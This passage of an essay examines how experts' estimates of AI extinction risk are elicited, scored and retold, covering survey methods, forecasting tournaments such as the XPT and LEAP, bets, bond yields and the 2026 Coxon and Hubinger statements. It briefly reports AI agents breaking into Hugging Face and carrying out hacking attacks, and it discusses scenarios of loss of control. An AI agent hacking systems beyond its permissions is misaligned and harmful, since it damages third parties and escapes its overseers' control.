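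No published survey of AI experts appears to have used either method. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of randomised response on any topic. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, did use list experiments on language models, to look for approval of things like torture and mass surveillance that was absent from their answers to direct questions.

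Even a perfect version of either method would assume that respondents have a belief to hide, and many researchers may not have one. Neither method can correct for self-deception, because founders who have talked themselves into a low estimate will report it in private too. Respondents could also still exaggerate to influence the published total, since secrecy protects them only from the personal consequences of their answers.

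The distortion may also be fairly small. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* analyzed 264 list experiments and found that the gap between direct and indirect answers was typically below 10 percentage points. If that held for AI risk, the true share of ESPAI respondents who put the risk at 10% or more might be 35% or 55%, but not 5% or 95%. This is only a rough guide, because none of the main topics in that analysis was much like extinction.

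### What people say they would pay

Experts can also mislead others by sincerely but wrongly predicting what they would do. *Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists have mostly measured it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they or others actually pay.

Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias vary. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstate their valuations by a factor of about three. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, left out studies that used different methods for the real and the imagined payments, because the method alone could create a gap. Across its 83 comparisons,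 the mean ratio of imagined to real payments was 2.6, but the median was only 1.35, because a few studies found very large gaps, one of them a factor of 25. The largest of these reviews, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), covers 131 studies. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports that its average ratio was almost two.

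Three techniques seem to reduce the gap between stated and actual values. Crane reports a 41% reduction from warning people that respondents tend to overstate (economists call this "cheap talk"), 99% from asking how certain they are of their answer, and 95% from stressing that their answers matter. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, later found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20%. The two results for cheap talk are compatible. If people say they would pay $20 but actually pay $10, closing 41% of the gap lowers the stated value to $15.90, about 20% less.

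Carson and Groves reject the idea of hypothetical bias. They argue that most of the experiments compare a question whose answer has consequences with one whose answer has none, and so can't show how people answer surveys that might influence policy. When the real choice is a voluntary donation, people also have a reason to give less than the cause is worth to them and let others pay, which explains some of the gap. They suspect that cheap talk lowers stated values partly by making people doubt the product or expect others not to pay. A field experiment in *Truth in Consequentiality* supports part of their view. It suggests that people can answer truthfully if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

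It is hard to know how much of this applies to experts on AI. Murphy and colleagues found that the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay grows with the amount, from almost nothing at a stated $10 to a factor of two at $32.50. Giving up a career to slow AI is a far larger sacrifice, but studies of purchases like hunting permits and strawberries are a poor guide to career decisions. Even the direction of the gap is uncertain, because in the mouse experiment described earlier more people pressed the button than said they would.

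Interviewers could easily borrow the question about certainty. When researchers use it, they often count an unsure "yes" as a "no". By that rule, Russell's "I'd probably press it" might count as a "no".

Telling respondents that their answers matter is riskier. It should make a yes-or-no answer about a specific policy more honest, but it also gives people who want that policy a reason to overstate their P(doom).

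### Why build it, then?

Stating a belief commits an expert to little, so many people prefer to judge experts by what they do. A common argument is that nobody who believed AI carried a 10% risk of extinction would build it, so the people building it can't really believe in the risk.

This leaves out how little most employees individually change the risk. Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which puts the added risk to the engineer's own life at about $10, and a good salary easily outweighs that. But across eight billion people, the same increase means an expected loss of 8,000 lives. So a selfish engineer would stay and a very altruistic one would leave, even if both put the total risk at 10%. And if the engineer works on safety, staying may lower the risk.

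Company leaders have more influence, so they usually argue that a careful builder is better than a careless one. Suppose the risk of extinction is 12% if the most reckless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction, and is sure that superintelligence will be built, should then help the careful company win. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent makes a similar argument about countries, saying that the United States can't pause because China won't.

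This reasoning is valid but very convenient. If three company leaders each believe their own company is the most careful, at least two are wrong.

Others may accept the danger because of their values. Someone who shares the assumptions of Bostrom's model could build superintelligence even at a risk far higher than 10%. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to keep AI from replacing humanity "speciesist". Someone with that view could expect AI to cause human extinction and still keep building it.

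Experts' career choices can reveal little about what they believe. Coxon left Anthropic over the danger from AI, while Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him about it, stayed to lead alignment science. Someone judging by their careers alone would conclude that only Coxon was worried.

Still, some acts are much better evidence of belief than others. Suppose that 40% of a company's employees are worried about AI risk. In a given year, 2% of them resign and cite the danger, as do 0.1% of the rest, who might do so to make an ordinary departure sound principled. Such a resignation raises the chance that an employee is worried from 40% to 93%. Staying lowers it only to 39.5%, because nearly everyone stays. These numbers are invented, but resignations are rare enough that something similar is probably true of real companies. So it is reasonable to take such a resignation seriously, but staying is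 only weak evidence that an employee thinks AI is safe.

A resignation is also stronger evidence of what someone believes when they give up more by resigning. Someone who gives up valuable shares is making a larger sacrifice than someone who has already sold them or has a better job waiting. Similarly, choosing a career in AI safety meant a fairly large sacrifice when the field was tiny and obscure, so it was a stronger sign of concern then than it is now that large companies pay well for the same work.

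Signing an open letter usually requires even less sacrifice. In 2023, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement included no probability, so someone who put the risk at 0.1% could honestly sign it. Decisions that delay a company's products are more persuasive. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company might do that to avoid lawsuits or another embarrassing break-in, even if no one there expected extinction.

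### Pensions and the end of the world

People who expect a catastrophe might also be expected to spend their savings. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod found that during the Cold War Americans had tended to save less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater, though many other things that affect saving also changed over those decades.

A moderate P(doom) should have only a small effect on retirement saving. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, roughly an American's chance of dying at the age of 60, and people of that age don't usually stop saving. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich also has less need of a pension, while someone who expects to lose their job to it has more. A researcher with a P(doom) of 10% and a well-funded retirement account is therefore being consistent, though the account would be much harder to explain if their P(doom) were 90%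 within five years.

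## Can honest answers be rewarded when extinction would leave nobody to pay?

Resignations and savings are rough evidence of what someone believes. Forecasting tournaments try to measure the probability a person assigns to an event, by paying people more the closer their stated probabilities come to what happens. This works well for elections and oil prices, but after extinction nobody would be left to make the payment or spend it.

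### Why the best-paid forecast is zero

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The best-known one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is

(*r* − *x*)²

where *r* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence *q* therefore expects a penalty of

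*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

which is smallest when *r* equals *q*. A rule that makes honesty the best policy in this way is called *proper*. Someone with a credence of 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 10%, but 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.13 for saying 30%.

If the event is extinction, nobody will collect the penalty in the first term. That leaves the forecaster only (1 − *q*)*r*² to minimize, which is smallest when *r* is zero, whatever *q* is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a more everyday example. An employee who is paid at the end of the quarter, and only if the firm still exists, should always say there is no chance of bankruptcy.

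Extinction breaks a proper scoring rule because the chance of payment depends on whether extinction happens. A low chance of payment would not break the rule by itself. Lehmann notes that a proper rule still works if the organisers will check only a few of the forecasts, because a fixed chance of payment shrinks every expected penalty by the same proportion.

A different scoring formula doesn't help. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic rule for rare events, which scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. This rule penalizes misreporting of small probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does. Under the Brier score, saying 0.01% when you believe 1% adds about a hundredth as much to your average penalty as saying 40% when you believe 50%. Under the logarithmic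 rule, it adds almost twice as much. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens, but after an extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

Even if humanity survives, most of today's experts won't live to be paid for a forecast about 2100. Researchers have therefore looked for something else that they can score within days.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

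One option is to reward people for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, splitting them into two separate teams, and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closest predictions win prizes.

The hope is that someone who expects the other team to research a question carefully will do best by doing the same, but people can also win by agreeing on an answer without careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. The careful answer is the only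 stable one if everybody knows that at least one of the three always works hard, if the prize is worth the effort, and if people who work hard expect to reach the same answer.

That last assumption fits AI risk poorly. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, and knows that the other team's median will be about 1%, earns most by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias from each other. They add that a large team is unlikely to miss even an obscure article that one forecaster has read. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But people who disagree about AI risk have often read the same articles and drawn opposite conclusions, and a larger team wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

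Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known within weeks, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In the second, which used reciprocal scoring, the prizes went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a control group, the winners were drawn by lot. Median errors in the first two groups were almost identical, at 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's mean, while the control group's median was 0.34 below it. On a second measure, which also counted how people expressed their uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the Brier score but still better than the lottery.

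Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, not people like themselves. They may have reasonably assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. On a question about extinction, the reference group would have no such incentive to be accurate, so the experiment shows less about that case than its good results suggest.

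### Answers that are more common than expected

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed another method in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Respondents pick an answer and also predict what share of respondents will pick each answer. Someone who picks answer *k* then scores

ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ)

Here *x̄*ₖ is the share of people who picked *k*, *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y*ⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer *j*. The first part rewards respondents whose answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and the organisers choose its weight, *α*.

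Suppose researchers are asked whether the chance of extinction from AI is above 10%, and 30% say yes. Those who say yes predicted that 25% would, and those who say no predicted 12%. The average prediction is then 15% for "yes" and 84% for "no" (geometric averages needn't add up to 100%). A "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.84), or −0.18. With *α* set to 1, the second part of the score subtracts almost nothing for those who predicted 25% and 0.11 for those who predicted 12%.

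The sceptics would have done better by lying, but they had no way of knowing that. People tend to treat their own opinion as slight evidence of what others think, so each side expects its own answer to be more common than the other side does. The sceptics expected 88% to say no, above the average prediction of 84%. Given what they expected, "no" was the better answer, and they lost because they misjudged how their colleagues would answer.

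Prelec's proof requires many respondents and assumes that everyone else answers honestly. It also assumes that people start with the same view of how opinions are distributed and differ only because of their private conclusions, which isn't true of AI researchers. A worried researcher might think that only 10% of her colleagues agree with her but expect them, after a year of alarming headlines, to predict 30%. She would then expect a higher score for a false "no" (ln(0.90/0.70), or 0.25) than for an honest "yes" (ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10).

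The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so a survey of P(doom) would have to use ranges. According to Lehmann, most experiments said to test the truth serum never explained it to participants and only told them that honest answers would earn the most. That claim alone is quite effective. In one experiment, people who made real donations gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked what they would donate said 77%. Others who were asked the same hypothetical question, but were first told that honest answers would earn the most, said 47%. But the claim is true only if the method's assumptions hold, and some AI researchers know enough game theory to realize this.

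In 2017 Prelec and colleagues suggested that an answer that is more popular than predicted is also likely to be correct. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most Americans may say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so "no" turns out to be more popular than predicted. In the example above, this rule would select the answer that the risk is above 10%, even though a 70% majority disagreed. But worried researchers can know that they are in a minority without having better information than everyone else, so I would not put much weight on that result.

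Both methods compare answers only with other answers. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams that share a mistake win the full prize, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth". Under the truth serum, respondents can coordinate on dishonest answers that earn at least as much as honest ones, even though the method doesn't simply pay people to side with the majority. In an experiment on a related method, players soon learned to do this, and Lehmann reports that people on a flat fee were more honest. A perfect truth serum would give anyone studying experts' beliefs what they need, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

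### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT applied reciprocal scoring to extinction. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general took part. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. For questions about dates after 2030, participants also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. The organisers offered money for accurate predictions and for explanations that persuaded others.

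The reciprocal score depended on participants' predictions about other people, so it gave them no reason to misreport their own beliefs and no direct reward for reporting them honestly.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
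|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI (AI experts only in the first column) | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants who gave low probabilities of extinction often argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places such as the Sahara and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those who gave higher probabilities mentioned engineered pathogens, among other things. The disagreement is partly about how hard it would be to kill everyone, so someone could think extinction very unlikely and still expect AI to do terrible damage.

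Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence like ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant wanted live calls instead of comment threads, and another remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details of the question had faded.

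Selection probably matters too. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which explains this pattern more simply than the lower estimates being more accurate. Someone who believes the risk is 30% will guess too high for groups whose medians are 3% and 0.38%, while someone who believes it is 0.1% won't be far off. The second person would get the better score even if the true risk were 30%. Karger and colleagues did find that the participants most worried about AI overestimated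 other people's long-range forecasts. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting each other, since many of them had discussed forecasts together for years.

Despite their disagreement, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Yet superforecasters gave a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons a 4% chance, almost twice the 2.13% they gave one caused by AI. They may have thought that work on AI risk had less funding relative to its importance. When the organisers asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. A low P(doom) is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks the problem deserves little attention.

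A later survey asked some of the participants to assume that by 2070 AI can cheaply replace human labour. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so doubts about whether such AI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement. However, only about two dozen experts answered, and the later question didn't specify AI as the cause.

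### Three years later

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
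| Actual score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but general progress in language models affected them all, so the real evidence is much weaker. It also concerns how fast AI improves, not whether improved AI kills people.

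Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks therefore don't support their 3% estimate, and the superforecasters' earlier record adds little support for their 0.38%. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that skill on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill on unprecedented ones. But the test is weak, because it used only 38 questions and the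 groups being compared hardly differed in accuracy.

Superforecasters have a reason to revise their estimate. They raised it more than fourfold when asked to assume very capable AI by 2070, and AI has since progressed much faster than they expected. Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

### Current figures from LEAP

More recent forecasts come from LEAP, which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, forecasters give a range as well as a best guess, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts spent a median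 of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

Surveying the same people twice can show whether they changed their minds, because the sample stays the same. In 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

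The survey on major risks ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains, it asked about a global catastrophe related to AI, with the same threshold as in the XPT: the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered for a world of slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

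| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the best current figures for what a broad group of experts believes, but they are for killing a tenth of humanity, a much lower threshold than extinction. They also leave out futures in which people survive but lose control. An expert who gives 10% here might give 1% for extinction and 30% for disempowerment.

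If the risk rises with the speed of progress, the typical expert's overall estimate for 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely rapid progress is. The 23% in LEAP's first report doesn't settle how likely that is, because it was a forecast share of votes and because the experts may have underestimated progress. In 2025, their median forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations in 2026.

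The experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. Experts in the XPT gave 20% without assuming rapid progress. The difference probably comes from who took part, since four years of faster progress than expected are unlikely to have reassured people. The XPT recruited people who specialise in existential risk, whereas LEAP looks for the experts a policymaker would be likely to consult.

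LEAP also asked all three groups about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. So superforecasters aren't generally less worried about AI than experts. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI with harmful goals.

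Researchers can also score forecasts of this smaller disaster. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happens by 2050, there is a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Nobody can score the forecast of 10% by 2100 in time to reward the people who gave it.

### Paying the pessimist first

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays the pessimist in advance, since the pessimist couldn't collect afterward. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

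In effect, this is a loan that the borrower never has to repay if the world ends. Let *S* be the sum the pessimist receives, *R* the repayment, *T* the number of years and *i* the interest rate, after inflation, at which the pessimist could otherwise borrow. If money is all that matters, the pessimist should accept when the chance of doom is above

1 − *S*(1 + *i*)^*T* / *R*

The threshold for Yudkowsky's bet is 50% with no interest, 35% at 2% interest and 6% at 5%. A debt that doubles over 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, so anyone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate should take Caplan's money even if they think AI is perfectly safe.

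Bets like this can distinguish someone who is nearly certain of doom from someone who dismisses it, but they are much less useful for telling apart the probabilities most experts give. At 2% interest, a fair repayment on a ten-year loan of $100 is $122 if the chance of doom is zero, and $135 if it is 10%. A lender who worries that the borrower will die, go bankrupt or refuse to pay could easily charge an extra $13 for that alone.

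The stakes are also too small to reveal much. Two public figures may risk $100 to make a point, so the bet is partly strategic answering. A bet worth a year's salary would be more informative, but it would only work if the pessimist wanted to spend the money soon and the optimist trusted someone who expects never to repay it.

### What interest rates might reveal

The interest that governments and companies pay on loans lasting decades reflects how much investors value money in the future. In *AGI and the EMH*, an essay from January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that these rates should therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either far richer or dead in twenty years. If either belief became common, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

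A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) expresses the argument:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *ρ* at 1%, *g* at 1% and *γ* at 1, the rate is 2% if there is no risk of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade adds about one percentage point. If there were no such risk but everyone expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

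When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the US government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of roughly 1.5%. They concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformative AI in the next few decades. Anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise.

Their argument is stronger against a confident forecast of explosive growth than against a moderate P(doom). If investors came to believe in a 10% chance of extinction per decade, the formula predicts that real rates would rise by about one point, but central banks, government debt and an ageing population can easily produce a rise of that size. By 2025 the thirty-year real rate was roughly a point higher than when they wrote, and these much more ordinary causes could explain the increase.

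Investors who do expect extinction also have little reason to correct the price. Someone who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money. If the catastrophe comes without warning, the market can stay wrong until the last day, and nobody will have gained by betting against it. The Brier score has the same problem, though in the market, people who would rather spend now can avoid it by borrowing cheaply.

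Expecting transformative AI also might not reduce saving. Some people save more because they fear for their jobs, and others may save more to buy shares if most of the gains from AI go to shareholders. Both would push interest rates down.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this could mean that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome, either extinction or enormous abundance, had become less likely. Bond prices can't show which, because investors would pay more for the same bond in each case.

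## What happens when the answers are retold to the public?

Most people learn what experts believe from headlines or short clips that abridge the experts' answers, and few look to bond yields or tournament results. An episode in September 2026 shows how much an answer can change in the retelling.

### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on training models, and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance at ">10% within the next decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), their colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones.

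Coxon was describing other people's beliefs. He gave no probability, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could honestly say that AI "could" kill us all. Hubinger did give a probability, but it covers a decade that ends in 2036.

Within days, writers had merged the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, although the article's opening summary keeps them separate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly, then restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the risk by that date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) instead understated the claim, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a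 "non-zero chance", which could also mean one in a billion.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, as Gaydio reported.

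Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, because many Americans had already turned against the industry over data centres and electricity prices. He also suggests an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, and Hubinger's number is still one person's estimate however many people repeat it.

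Not everyone took the statements as a warning. Axios reported that many saw Hubinger's post as a "communications gaffe" or as "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon answered the marketing charge by saying that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good defence, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed at the company.

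Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took the statements almost as a threat. Unlike a weather forecaster, who has no part in making the storm, Hubinger works for a company that is trying to build what he fears, so his forecast also sounds like a confession. Newport is right that this matters, since the people giving the number can do something about the risk. But he also changes what the number refers to. He supposes that Hubinger meant agents like those behind the summer's hacking attacks, and doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own. Hubinger had said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence.

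### A measured 10% and a guessed 10%

Much of the irritation was about using a percentage at all. A researcher may say 10% to express deep uncertainty, but many listeners hear something like a measured failure rate. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that people assume an expert's probability comes from a well-understood procedure because most probabilities they come across do, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who gives a portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number.

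A measured 10% and a guessed 10% should affect a listener differently. Suppose an engineer runs a new pump 1,000 times and it fails 100 times. The true failure rate is very probably between 8% and 12%, and anyone who thought it was 1% should change their mind. Now suppose nobody has tested the pump, and one of ten equally knowledgeable engineers guesses 10% while the other nine guess 1%. A listener who trusts them equally might take the average, 1.9%. Someone who heard only the engineer who guessed 10%, and mistook the guess for a test result, would believe a figure about five times as high.

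A speaker's job title makes these numbers easier to misread. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume it is an expert estimate in the usual sense. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Gold objects that there are no past cases to estimate from. Shendruk complains that the number is backed by the speaker's reputation rather than data.

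Gold wants researchers to warn people without using numbers, and Shendruk dismisses the numbers as worthless. Shendruk goes too far, because a guess by someone who has studied a problem for years is still evidence, though weak. If experts' guesses were worthless, the low ones would be no reason to relax. Lohn (2026) is more moderate in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, allowing that subjective expert judgment may be the best evidence available.

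Measuring and guessing are also less distinct than the critics suggest. Katja Grace's blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, gives the example of a disease that a million people catch every year. No patient is perfectly average, so even here a prognosis takes some judgment, though a doctor can start from a measured rate.

Experts could explain all this whenever they give a number. Valentine suggests they say that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that 20% is their answer if forced to choose. But Valentine admits that such a caveat is rarely quoted along with the number. Hubinger's post included a short caveat, "I personally think", but *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reported that Hubinger had "confidently declared" the likelihood.

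Even an accurate number might not help the public much. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a story about planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They never seriously asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so a perfect forecast would still have left them unprepared. Similarly, someone who knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would not know what form the danger would take or which laws would reduce it.

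### Half of the engineers

The best-known retelling of experts' estimates compares AI to a plane. In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" (also the title of Jones's paper on economic growth). They said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. They then asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die.

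The figure came from the 2022 round of ESPAI. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 738 responded, some only in part. The relevant question, about human inability to control advanced AI, was answered by 162 people, and their median answer was 10%. "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant about 81 people. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which the talk left out.

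The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim that year and pointed out how few answers it was based on. Sundin also corrected it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, and named the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who had spread it.

The 83% of researchers who never responded are a much larger source of uncertainty than the small number who answered this question. If the 162 who answered were typical of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, the median was again 10%.

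Choosing the question that produced the highest answers was also misleading. The 149 people asked about "future AI advances" in 2022 gave a median of 5%, half as much. Grace defends the surveys by pointing out that all four versions of the question about extinction-like outcomes got similar results. But three of the four medians in 2023 were 5%, so her argument supports saying that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance, not that half see at least 10%.

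A later version used better evidence, though Raskin still spoke of "50% of the engineers". It appeared in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, a 2023 NBC interview, where the presenter, Lester Holt, replied, "Leave me at the gate!" The interview refers to a survey in which nearly half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. That matches ESPAI's five-outcome question, on which 48% gave at least that chance in 2022.

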